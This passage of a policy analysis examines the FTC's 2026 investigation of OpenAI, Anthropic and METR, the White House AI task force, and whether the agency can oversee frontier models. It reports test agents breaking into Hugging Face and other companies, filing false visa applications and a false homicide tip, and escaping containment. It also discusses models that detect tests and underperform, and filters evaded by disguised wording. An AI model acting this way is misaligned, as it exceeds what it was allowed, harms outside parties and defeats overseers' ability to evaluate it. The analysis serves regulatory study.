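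In August, the US Justice Department filed in support of xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on nudification tools (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The filing compared Minnesota's law with the federal laws against the same kind of harm (Mealey's, 2026, *U.S. Expresses Interest In x.AI's Nudification Suit; Minnesota Moves To Dismiss*). The department also prosecutes people for publishing fake nudes. The two positions are consistent if one thinks the law should punish the user rather than restrict the tool, which is close to the FTC's reasoning when it set aside the Rytr order.

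On September 4, Judge Donovan Frank refused xAI's request to block Minnesota's AI nudification law. He found that xAI had not shown irreparable harm and did not decide whether the law violated the First Amendment, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026). The company had waited almost three months after the law's enactment to sue, which suggested to him that it felt little urgency. On October 2, a federal appeals court put the law on hold while the lawsuit continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

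The FTC based its letters to the 12 nudify websites on the duty to remove pictures, not on a ban on making them, so the letters do not depend on this case. But if the courts ultimately strike down Minnesota's law on free speech grounds, Congress would have trouble passing a similar federal ban. The FTC would then have to rely on Section 5 to act against the tools, and it would need evidence of what each one was built to do and how people used it.

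## The 2026 investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR

The FTC has no law comparable to the TAKE IT DOWN Act that specifically covers AI agents breaking into strangers' computers. It is investigating such incidents under Section 5, the same general power it used to question OpenAI in 2023, when it was mostly concerned with what ChatGPT told people.

### The 2023 demand to OpenAI

In July 2023 the Washington Post published a 20-page civil investigative demand that the FTC had sent to OpenAI. The agency wanted to know whether the company had handled users' data unfairly or deceptively, and whether its products had harmed people in other ways, such as damaging their reputations. It asked OpenAI to describe complaints that ChatGPT had made false or harmful statements about real people, and to explain what it had done to reduce such statements. It also asked where the training data came from,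 how the company assessed risks before releasing a model, and what it knew about how much users trusted the answers. Some questions concerned a March 2023 software bug that had shown some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that the demand had leaked, but promised to work with the FTC and said he was confident the company followed the law. The agency does not appear to have announced a complaint, a settlement or a decision to close the case, so outsiders can't tell whether it found no violation or moved on to other work. Investigators could still use OpenAI's answers to compare what the company said in 2023 about assessing risks with what it did three years later.

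### The investigation since the summer of 2026

The FTC confirmed the new investigation on September 30, 2026, after the New York Post had reported it, and told CBS News that it had opened the case in the summer. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that the case was opened before OpenAI disclosed in July that models it was testing had compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) also says the case was opened before the incident.

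If these dates are right, the Hugging Face breach probably did not prompt the investigation, although it may have since become a large part of it. The FTC's original purpose in investigating is not publicly known.

The FTC has said little on the record. It confirmed the October demands (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*), but most of the detail about them comes from an unnamed source (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). An FTC spokesperson later confirmed the demands for testimony (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

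| Date in 2026 | What the FTC confirmed | What else reporters learned, mostly from unnamed people |
|---|---|---|
| September 30 | It was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers | METR was part of the investigation; Ferguson was preparing demands for documents and testimony |
| October 14 | It had sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic about possible consumer protection violations | Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies; other AI organizations would receive demands later |
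| October 26 | It had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and people at other AI companies had received such demands too | No names of the executives or of the other companies |

FTC investigations can end in civil penalties, as ABC News remarked in coverage relayed by Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), but a long consent order is the more realistic risk for OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC usually can't get a penalty for a first violation of Section 5, and neither company appears to be under an earlier FTC order that it could have breached.

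OpenAI responded to the October demands by promising to "engage constructively with the FTC". In *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, Stanciuc (2026) found no statement from Anthropic in the reports about the demands.

### Who the injured consumers are

A practice is unfair only if it injures consumers or is likely to. This requirement is hard to apply to the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI had not yet released the models and nobody was using them as a product. If the breach injured any consumers, they were probably Hugging Face's users rather than OpenAI's.

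The FTC has won a case like that before. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a company let people create checks on its website without properly verifying that they controlled the bank accounts. Fraudsters used the site to draw money from strangers' accounts. A federal appeals court held the company responsible for an unfair practice, even though the victims were not its customers and the fraudsters had made the checks. The court also counted the time and trouble of getting the money back as an injury.

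Many of Hugging Face's users are individual developers or small firms, and courts have let the FTC treat small businesses as consumers. Suppose a break-in at a platform like this forces 50,000 users to replace their passwords and access keys. If each spends half an hour on it and an hour of their time is worth $60, the injury is:

50,000 × 0.5 × $60 = $1,500,000

The FTC could fairly call this harm substantial, because a small harm to many people can qualify. But if the intruder reached only internal systems and no user had to do anything, the main victim would be the platform. A company of that size fits the term "consumer" less well, and it can sue for its own losses.

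The Anthropic incidents that became public in October 2026 fit the test less well. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that one of the company's test models had submitted 20 visa applications to the State Department. The department processed none of them, and an official said the model had not compromised the department's systems. Police in Philadelphia said they had received a false homicide tip from an Anthropic model. The government has good reason to object to both incidents, but a government department is not a consumer. The tip could have hurt an innocent suspect or a victim's family, though the FTC would need evidence that it did or was likely to.

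The agency would probably do better to challenge how a company runs its tests than to challenge a single incident. It could argue that letting powerful agents act without adequate containment is "likely to cause" injury, even if the first few incidents did little damage. The developers' own warnings would support this argument. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that AI agents could become capable of shutting down the internet in as little as six months. Anthropic will find it hard to dismiss the danger as speculative after that statement. Still, a forecast about future agents does not show that a particular test was dangerous, so the FTC would need the test's logs and settings.

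The FTC could more easily show that the victims could not have avoided the harm, because they did not know the test was happening. A developer might reply that a private experiment is not a practice "in or affecting commerce", but that argument seems weak when the experiment is a step toward a commercial product and its effects reach another company's systems.

The dispute would then be over whether the test's benefits outweighed its harms. Testing a model's dangerous abilities before release protects the public, and a test that is too artificial may miss them. The FTC would have to show that the developer could have contained the test better without making it much less informative. The developer's engineers will know far more about this technical question than most FTC lawyers do. Developers may also test less, or disclose fewer incidents, if every accident in a safety test leads to a lawsuit.

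Chairman Ferguson seems unlikely to accept the excuse that a model acted on its own. *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (Bolt, 2026) reports that he warned in September that the humans responsible for a "rogue" AI would have to answer for it. But even if the FTC proved its case, it would need a precise order. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order that required a medical laboratory to run a reasonable data security program, because it did not tell the company specifically what to do. An order telling an AI developer to test its models "safely" would have the same defect. The FTC might instead specify which tests the developer must isolate from the internet, what it must log and when a person must stop the run. It would need technologists to write those terms.

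### Whether a safety policy is a claim to consumers

The FTC's request for marketing materials suggests that it is also considering deception claims. An advertisement that calls a chatbot safe is clearly aimed at consumers. Frontier developers' policies on how they test and secure their models are a harder case, because the main readers of these policies are researchers, officials, investors and journalists.

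A developer could say, probably correctly, that almost none of its subscribers have read its safety policy. But few people read privacy policies either, and the FTC has brought many deception cases over those. Some customers also read safety policies closely. A hospital choosing an AI system, for example, may ask for the policy before it signs a contract.

Suppose a developer writes in its policy that it runs all tests of hacking ability in sealed environments, but its records show that three of 40 test environments were connected to the internet. The claim is false. The FTC would not have to find anyone who was injured, but it would have to show that the claim was material to customers. The agency presumes this for express claims, though the developer could try to rebut the presumption. Someone who pays $20 a month for help with e-mail gets the same product whether or not the company sealed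 the tests of a model it hasn't released. A hospital has more reason to care, because careless testing may be a sign of careless security in general.

The FTC could do little with vaguer language. "We care deeply about safety" is likely to pass as puffery, and "we aim to isolate our tests" allows for failure. A developer can also revise its policy before doing something the old version ruled out. If the developer announces the change clearly, the FTC will have trouble showing that the developer misled anyone, even if the new policy is worse.

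Walker cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of potential incidents, including some previously unknown to the public. Many of these may be false alarms. A company's silence about an incident may be deceptive if it makes the company's other statements misleading, but silence alone is not. If a company advertised a spotless testing record while investigating a serious breach, the FTC would have a good case.

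In its July proposal on AI accuracy, the FTC read general marketing much more broadly. According to Techdirt's description of the theory, users expect accurate answers because companies promote their models as helpful. By the same reasoning, a company that promotes its model as safe may be implying that it tests its models responsibly. The agency would struggle to justify accepting the first inference but not the second. But courts may find both too loose. In 2004 the FTC declined to challenge Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" as false advertising. A case based on a specific false statement would be safer, like the agency's case over Workado's accuracy figure.

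### Why METR can be asked for evidence

METR tests what frontier models can do, including how long a task an AI agent can complete on its own. Developers sometimes give METR access to a model before release.

It is unclear whether METR is itself under investigation. Capelouto and Gold reported that the FTC was investigating METR together with the companies, while Bot Mutiny, relaying CBS News, wrote that the agency planned to request information from METR. The second description fits the law better. METR probably falls outside Section 5 because it is a nonprofit, but the FTC can demand evidence from any organization that has it.

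METR may have test results that a developer never published and messages about what it was allowed to test. In the Evolv case, the FTC alleged that the company had helped remove unfavorable findings from an outside evaluation, which gives investigators another reason to examine METR's records. In its 2025 report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication. This disclosure makes it hard to accuse METR of hiding anything, but an investigator would still want to see the earlier drafts, especially if OpenAI had cited the report as independent evidence of safety. METR may know much less about accidents in tests that developers run themselves.

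A demand could make this kind of evaluation harder. METR is a small organization, and answering 50 pages of questions would take a lot of time and run up legal fees. Developers might also share less with outside evaluators if they expected the FTC to read what they shared.

An overly broad demand could also violate the First Amendment. Techdirt reported that a federal court found in May 2026 that an FTC investigation of a transgender health nonprofit was unconstitutional, and that the agency sued the nonprofit a month later. METR publishes its views on AI risk as well as its test results. It would have a serious objection to FTC questions about its opinions or donors, but a much weaker one to a request for records of particular tests of particular models.

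### The Super Intelligence Force

Ferguson is also one of four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI. Its name follows the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on September 29. According to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026), the order directs federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

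Trump announced the task force's leaders on October 4. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Ferguson; Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The Vice President and the defense and Treasury secretaries are members (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and Congress has given it neither legal authority nor a budget.

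The Super Intelligence Force held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted a charter, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). It has 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. It asked the President's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". A White House account of the meeting, which Bloomberg obtained, mentioned no discussion of new laws or rules.

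On the day Trump signed the executive order, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk signed a one-page accord with him at the White House, agreeing to police their own development of AI. Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but it contains no penalties or timeline. Walker noted that its rules were similar to what the companies were already doing.

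On October 9, after Anthropic told the government about its incidents, the task force's leaders announced that AI companies must disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," they said in a statement that Curi and colleagues published in full. The leaders did not explain what would happen to a company that refused. Michael is to build the reporting system. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the announcement a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

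### Whether the FTC could enforce the accord or the mandate

The FTC cannot enforce either one directly, because neither is a statute or an FTC rule. Ferguson's seat on the task force does not change this. The agency could still use Section 5 in some cases where a company ignores them.

| | What it asks of companies | What the FTC could do about a breach |
|---|---|---|
| The September accord | To police their own development | Bring a deception case if a signatory broke a specific promise that mattered to consumers |
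| The October mandate | To disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm | Bring an unfairness case if silence kept consumers from protecting themselves |

To enforce the accord, the FTC would have to treat a promise to the President as a claim to consumers. This is possible, as Zweifel-Keegan argues, because the companies made the promise publicly and could expect customers to hear of it. However, a one-page pledge may contain few sentences precise enough to prove false. Microsoft and Amazon made no promise in the accord, so the FTC could not use it against them. A company thinking only about legal risk might also have made no promise.

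The FTC can build on its data security work to support the mandate. FTC staff wrote in 2022 that a company may violate Section 5 by failing to disclose a breach when the information would help people protect themselves, even if no breach notification law applies. Suppose a developer learns that its agent has copied the passwords of 5,000 customers of an online shop, and tells nobody for two months. The FTC would have a good unfairness case, because the customers could have changed their passwords within minutes and telling the shop would have cost the developer almost nothing. If the agent had only filled in forms on a government website, the same delay would defy the task force but probably not violate Section 5.

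A consent order would give the FTC a much firmer basis for requiring incident reports. The order could require OpenAI or Anthropic to report certain incidents to the agency within a fixed number of days, and a company that missed the deadline would risk civil penalties. But the duty would apply only to companies that had agreed to such an order or lost a case.

### Ferguson's two roles

Ferguson now helps lead a task force that wants companies to report their incidents, and he chairs the FTC, which may sue them over those incidents. The FTC Act limits how much the agency can disclose of the material it compels from companies, but it is unclear whether the FTC may use what they report to the task force. Until the government settles this, a company's lawyers may advise it to disclose as little as possible, which would defeat the purpose of the reporting system.

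His role could also complicate a case against Anthropic. In their October statement, Ferguson and the other leaders described the incidents as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". If the FTC brought a case before its own administrative judge, Anthropic could eventually appeal to the commissioners, including Ferguson, and could argue that he had already made up his mind. A federal appeals court accepted a similar argument in *Cinderella Career and Finishing Schools v. FTC* (1970), throwing out an FTC order because the chairman had given a speech during the case that appeared to prejudge it.

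Ferguson could reply that the statement was about the government's response and did not address Section 5. The FTC could avoid most of the problem by suing in federal court, where a judge would decide the case. If Ferguson had to step aside in an administrative case, Mark Meador would be the only commissioner left to decide it, unless the Senate had confirmed a third.

### Why the FTC is investigating now

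Some people see the investigation as overdue because models under test have repeatedly affected outsiders who had not agreed to take part, and the federal government has mostly left safety to the companies. OpenAI also faced legal action from others around the same time. Walker reported that on September 28, Florida's attorney general sought a temporary court order against the company, arguing that its safety measures were too weak. The next day, a public interest law group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, calling its conduct an "unfair business practice". Unlike that group, the FTC can compel documents from several developers before it files a lawsuit.

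The accord does not make the investigation unnecessary, because a voluntary agreement does not suspend Section 5. News of the investigation came one day after the signing, as Ruberry (2026) pointed out in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, but the FTC had opened the case months earlier. Raw Story's *Trump admin quietly opens broad probe after handshake 'self-regulation' deal* (2026) contrasted the inquiry with Trump's recent praise for the industry's ability to police itself. Self-policing has had some success. On September 28, OpenAI said it would halt the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had done badly in safety tests.

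A less favorable explanation is political pressure. Anthropic warned in its filing to go public that it would probably remain the subject of disproportionate government scrutiny, Curi reported. The FTC sent Anthropic executives demands to testify on October 26, the day the company pitched its shares to investors. The agency's spokesperson confirmed the demands but did not name the other companies whose people had received them. Since the President can fire FTC commissioners at will, a company has reason to ask whether the White House influences whom the agency investigates. The case against the transgender health nonprofit gives METR reason to ask the same question.

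The known facts do not prove that the FTC singled out Anthropic. OpenAI received a demand of about the same length on the same day in October, and Anthropic's disclosures had given investigators plenty to ask about. The agency may also have chosen October 26 without regard to the share sale. But by naming only one company that day, the FTC needlessly added to the suspicion.

Ferguson has suggested a third explanation. On September 15 he said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption together. He was giving his personal opinion and named no company, but the week before, Amodei had called for slower development and for permission to coordinate the slowdown with rivals. Ferguson thinks such rules would protect the leading developers from newcomers. According to Walker, Ferguson later said that AI companies were trying to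 panic Americans into supporting a regulatory "moat".

His suspicion has some basis, since a large developer can pay for compliance staff more easily than a startup can. An FTC order would not have the same effect, because it would bind only the company that had done something wrong. But wanting protection from competition is not a violation, and antitrust law generally allows companies to lobby for rules that would hurt their competitors. The rules might also be justified even if they would benefit the companies asking for them.

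Ferguson's remarks could weaken an unfairness case. To win such a case over a risky test, the FTC would have to convince a judge that the danger was real. The developer's lawyers could quote Ferguson, the agency's chairman, who has accused the industry of spreading panic. He could reply that he objects to the policies the companies want and does not deny every risk they describe. He has also said that companies should not release unsafe AI systems.

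Anthropic told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and force it to change the design of its models. Companies that sell shares must warn of serious risks, so this is not an admission that it broke the law. But it shows that Anthropic thought the FTC might affect how it builds its models as well as how it advertises them.

The later demands may show which explanation is most accurate. If the FTC asks Google, Meta and xAI the same questions about their tests, it will be harder to argue that the agency is punishing Anthropic. If it asks METR mostly about its donors and its opinions on regulation, the investigation will look less like consumer protection.

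## How the FTC's capacity compares with what frontier models demand

The FTC is investigating accidents that happened while developers were testing their own models. To prevent a worse accident, someone would have to examine the models and the tests beforehand. That involves at least six tasks, and the FTC has experience with only some of them.

### The tasks of frontier oversight

Tests for dangerous capabilities check, before a model's release, whether it could help someone make a weapon or break into computers. Testers might ask the model expert questions, or give it hacking tools and a copy of a company's network to attack. In October 2026 the data company Scale published DualChem, a test meant to help government agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

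Such tests can easily miss what an agent is able to do. If an agent succeeds at a break-in once in 50 attempts and testers run it 20 times, the chance of seeing no success is 0.98^20, or about 67 percent. A criminal who ran it 500 times would almost certainly get in. A low score can also result from poor instructions, missing tools or a model that detects the test and performs below its ability.

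A safety case is a developer's written argument, with evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use. The developer might argue that one filter blocks dangerous requests and a second blocks dangerous answers. If each filter misses 10 percent of attacks and the misses are unrelated, only 1 percent of attacks get past both. If the same disguised wording fools both, up to 10 percent get through. A reviewer has to work out which figure is closer to the truth, and the developer may never have tested the two filters together.

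For both tasks, outside testers need access to the model before its public release, often with its safeguards switched off, because safeguards can hide what the model can do. They may also need internal logs, since a developer can use a new model inside the company before releasing it.

Some test results are too dangerous to publish, such as a model's answers to a good test of its knowledge of biological weapons. The people who write and grade such a test may need security clearances, and their agency needs secure rooms and computers with no internet connection.

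Investigating an incident means reconstructing what a model did and why. According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on July 16, 2026, before it knew who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI said its agent had broken in during a test for which the company had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left a test connected to the internet. Investigators need the agent's commands, the network records and the test settings. They may also have to rerun the test to learn whether a different setting would have stopped the agent.

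Someone also needs the power to delay a release when the results are bad. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic in June 2026, which led to the takedown of its Fable and Mythos models. The government lifted the controls within weeks. It took a softer approach with OpenAI, which agreed to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners for about two weeks while officials tested it. A White House official later said that for a public release "no such permission is required or granted".

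### What the FTC could do about each task

The FTC is well equipped to obtain records but poorly equipped to run tests:

| Task | Legal authority | People and tools | Evidence that it has done this or something like it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Can demand a developer's test results, but cannot make it submit a model for testing | A small staff of technologists; no known facility for testing frontier models | None for frontier models; in the Workado and IntelliVision cases it relied on other people's results |
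| Judging a safety case | Can challenge false or unsupported claims, and practices whose harms outweigh their benefits | Lawyers and economists used to weighing evidence; few known AI specialists | In the Evolv case it challenged a company's account of an outside test |
| Access to unreleased models and logs | Can compel files, written answers and testimony, with a court's help if a company refuses | Technologists who can specify and read logs | The 2023 demand to OpenAI and the October 2026 demands to OpenAI and Anthropic |
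| Handling dangerous information | Must protect the confidential material it compels | Secure storage for intimate images; no known unit for classified or weapons-related tests | Trade secrets and graphic evidence |
| Investigating incidents | Section 5, if an incident injured consumers or was likely to | Lawyers and technologists who have worked on data breaches | Data breach cases; the 2026 investigation is unfinished |
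| Delaying a release | Can ask a court for an injunction if a company is about to break the law | Trial lawyers, who would need experts on the danger | Courts have halted alleged scams at its request, but no model release |

The FTC may have more power to obtain files than it has used. The FTC Act lets investigators demand electronic files, and a model's weights are electronic files. But the FTC would need expensive computers to run a frontier model, and a leak of the weights could do more harm than the violation under investigation. Its technologists would do better to run an agreed set of tests on the developer's machines. The developer would probably have to consent, because a civil investigative demand compels a company to produce evidence but does not clearly require it to host tests.

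The FTC also needs a possible violation before it can investigate, and a new model's power is not one. The agency could instead study the model by sending its developer a 6(b) order, but Ferguson has said that such studies usually take about five years, by which time the model would be long out of date.

### CAISI

The federal body closest to doing this work is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models. It began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden and became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn of 2026, though most of its record is under the older name.

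CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models (Fortune (2026)). The FTC has no comparable record. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that many people think CAISI has some of the best technical staff in Washington. That staff includes Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI.

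CAISI has about $15 million for 2026, from a $10 million appropriation and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. The FTC requested $10 million for the same year to enforce the TAKE IT DOWN Act alone. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, considers CAISI's budget too small for the tasks the administration has given it (IFP). FedScoop (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, agreed in January that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources". Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer.

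The money seems to make a difference. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. This evidence is imperfect because CAISI may report problems to developers or officials in private.

CAISI is also weak because no one is required to act on its findings. The center seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the export controls took it offline, but Transformer concludes that its findings had little influence on the decision. The White House and Cabinet officials who fought over the matter had far more influence, and none of those Transformer names came from the FTC.

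Political control has tightened since. In April the White House removed the center's new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, and Republican Senator Ted Budd wrote to Kratsios and the national cyber director about the reports (Office of Senator Budd (2026)). The ban may have exceptions, because NIST, the center's parent institute, lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16.

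Two former officials told the Associated Press that, by November, officials at the center had been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Critics fear this could lead the center to alter or mute its findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the President could bring it more money and attention. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had already relayed a report that three senior officials would move there.

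In August the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, including their hacking abilities (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). It had not released the text when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Without the text, a consumer agency cannot simply check whether a developer met the government's own standard.

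### Which of the FTC's skills carry over

An investigator who has worked on false advertising knows how to get a company's records, find the claim a customer would have relied on, and compare it with what the company knew at the time. These skills apply to a frontier developer's promise to isolate its tests as well as to Workado's accuracy figure. A developer under a consent order would also have to submit reports for years, and FTC staff have the experience to recognize evasive answers in them.

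Enforcing the TAKE IT DOWN Act gives staff some useful practice for investigating a rogue agent. Both jobs require them to match requests to server logs, protect sensitive files and establish exactly when something happened. Comparing hashes could also help show whether the model copy a developer hands over is the one involved in an incident.

Congress set the test for a removal case, which is whether the platform received a valid request and still had the picture up 48 hours later. No statute sets a threshold for a model's ability to help with a chemical weapon, so the tester has to decide which steps are hard, which of those a criminal could already look up, and how much help would be too much. Someone could handle thousands of removal complaints without learning to make these judgments.

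Assessing autonomous behavior is just as different from checking image removal. A platform's software handles each removal request in much the same way, but an agent may take different steps each time it runs. Suppose an agent escapes its test environment in four of 100 runs, and in one of 100 after the developer rewrites its instructions. The new instructions may have helped, but a difference that small could easily be chance. Even a much larger trial would not establish how the agent behaves in situations nobody thought to test. Evaluators such as METR and CAISI work on these problems, but nothing the FTC has published suggests it has a team doing so.

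### Is general consumer law enough?

Ferguson and the privacy lawyer Cobun Zweifel-Keegan have argued that existing law applies to the companies behind autonomous agents. They are right, and the FTC has already sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic.

The FTC has not announced any outcome of its 2023 investigation of OpenAI, and it does not appear to have completed a case against any developer over the safety of a frontier model. Its successful AI cases mostly involved small companies with little evidence for their claims, while a frontier developer has thousands of pages of test results and can afford to argue about all of them.

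Several members of Congress want a system that acts earlier and focuses on larger harms. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025 that the government test the most powerful models before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. According to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. These proposals rest on the assumption that nobody should wait for an injury on this scale and then sue, even if the FTC does its present job well.

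The FTC's history suggests that its enforcement is too slow for frontier models. The agency announced its case against Workado 19 months after the company began selling its detector. That delay is reasonable for a misleading accuracy figure, but developers can release and replace several generations of frontier models in that time. An injunction would be faster, but the FTC cannot yet measure the danger it would have to prove to get one.

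Checking models only before release would also miss some risks. OpenAI had not released the prototype involved in the Hugging Face breach, so a law that controlled only releases would have applied too late. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by covering internal use as well.

The claim that consumer law addresses the wrong harms is only partly right. A cyberattack that emptied thousands of bank accounts would be both a consumer injury and a disaster, and Section 5 covers practices that are "likely to cause" injury. Many harms also fall below the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. If an agent forces 50,000 people to change their passwords, an emergency power designed for catastrophes will help them little, and a consumer agency may be their best source of help.

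### Testing by one agency, enforcement by another

A third approach would leave testing to specialists and let the FTC enforce the rules. Representative Don Beyer's AI Foundation Model Transparency Act comes close to this. It would direct the FTC to set disclosure rules for the largest models, working with the Commerce Department, NIST and the White House science office, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*. Beyer wants "some insight into how they're being trained and how they're being tested". Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports the bill, thinks transparency would encourage companies to compete on safety.

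This division worked well in the IntelliVision case, where the FTC could rely on NIST's published test scores. It also suits an agency with few AI specialists, but it goes against what the Future of Life Institute describes as one of the original aims for the Office of Technology, to rely less on outside consultants.

It would be harder to repeat with frontier models. CAISI has largely stopped publishing its test results, and developers give it access to their models voluntarily. A developer might refuse if it expected the results to appear in an FTC complaint, so CAISI would risk losing access by sharing them. Congress could solve this by making the tests mandatory, or by letting the FTC see only whether the results matched the developer's public claims.

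The choice of which models to cover also matters. Beyer's bill would apply to models with more than 10 million monthly users, says Legisletter's *H.R. 8094*. This makes sense for consumer protection, but a prototype that escapes from a test has no users at all. The FRONTIER Act instead covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or steps of arithmetic. Engineers often estimate training operations as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, the pieces of words in the training data. For a model with one trillion weights and 20 trillion tokens:

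6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26

That model would be covered before anyone used it. The measure's weakness is that smaller models can also be dangerous, especially as training methods improve.

Lau and colleagues mention a July Bloomberg report that the White House might create an independent body to vet AI models with industry's help. It would be similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which brokers regulate themselves under government supervision. Such a body could pay engineers better than the FTC can. But the companies it tested would presumably help fund it, and events in 2026 have given few reasons to trust those companies to assess their own accidents.

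### Do narrower duties build the agency up?

Congress could instead expand the FTC's role gradually, by making it responsible for one specific harm at a time. The TAKE IT DOWN Act was the only enacted law on the selective list in Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) as of August 3. The tracker describes a role for the FTC in at least 11 pending bills about developers or users of AI, on subjects such as chatbots, labels for AI-made content and prices set by algorithm.

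A new duty might bring the FTC money, staff and experience that it could use elsewhere, but it can also leave fewer people for other work unless Congress funds it in addition to existing duties. When the agency requested 19 positions to enforce the TAKE IT DOWN Act, it also proposed to shrink its consumer protection staff overall. If all 11 bills became law and each needed 19 people, they would take up 209 positions, or 38 percent of the 551 that the agency proposed for consumer protection.

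How much the FTC learns about AI also depends on which duties Congress gives it. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would let people authorize AI agents to act for them on large online platforms. The FTC would register the providers of these agents and write rules on technical standards and compliance assessments. To do this well, it would have to learn how agents fail, which is close to what someone investigating the Hugging Face breach needs to know. It would learn much less from checking that a chatbot reminds teenagers to take a break.

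The evidence so far supports the pessimists, but it comes from one law that has been in force for half a year. The evidence would look different if the FTC had filled the 19 positions with engineers and lent some of them to the investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, but the agency has not said whether it did.

### The federal bills

None of the bills that would create federal duties for frontier developers appears to have become law by early December 2026. The ones that matter most for the FTC divide the work in quite different ways:

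| Proposal | What the FTC would do | What others would do | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Accountability Act (2025) | Receive companies' assessments of high-stakes algorithms | No frontier testing | Introduced in both chambers; last action September 2025 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | No stated role | Energy Department tests the most powerful models before release | Introduced |
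| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (2026) | Write disclosure rules within a year | Commerce, NIST and the White House science office help | Sent to a House committee on March 26 |
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act (2026 draft) | Write minimum safeguards for chatbots and enforce rules on labeling content | Energy Department evaluates advanced systems, which cannot launch until developers comply | Draft, not formally introduced when last reported |
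| AI AGENT Act (2026) | Register and oversee providers of certain agents | Independent bodies certify, if the FTC recognizes them | Introduced in July |
| AI Kill Switch Act (2026) | No stated role | Homeland Security can order action after an incident | Introduced in July |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | No stated role | Commerce oversees auditors and can suspend a model | Introduced July 23; no House floor vote by September 17 |

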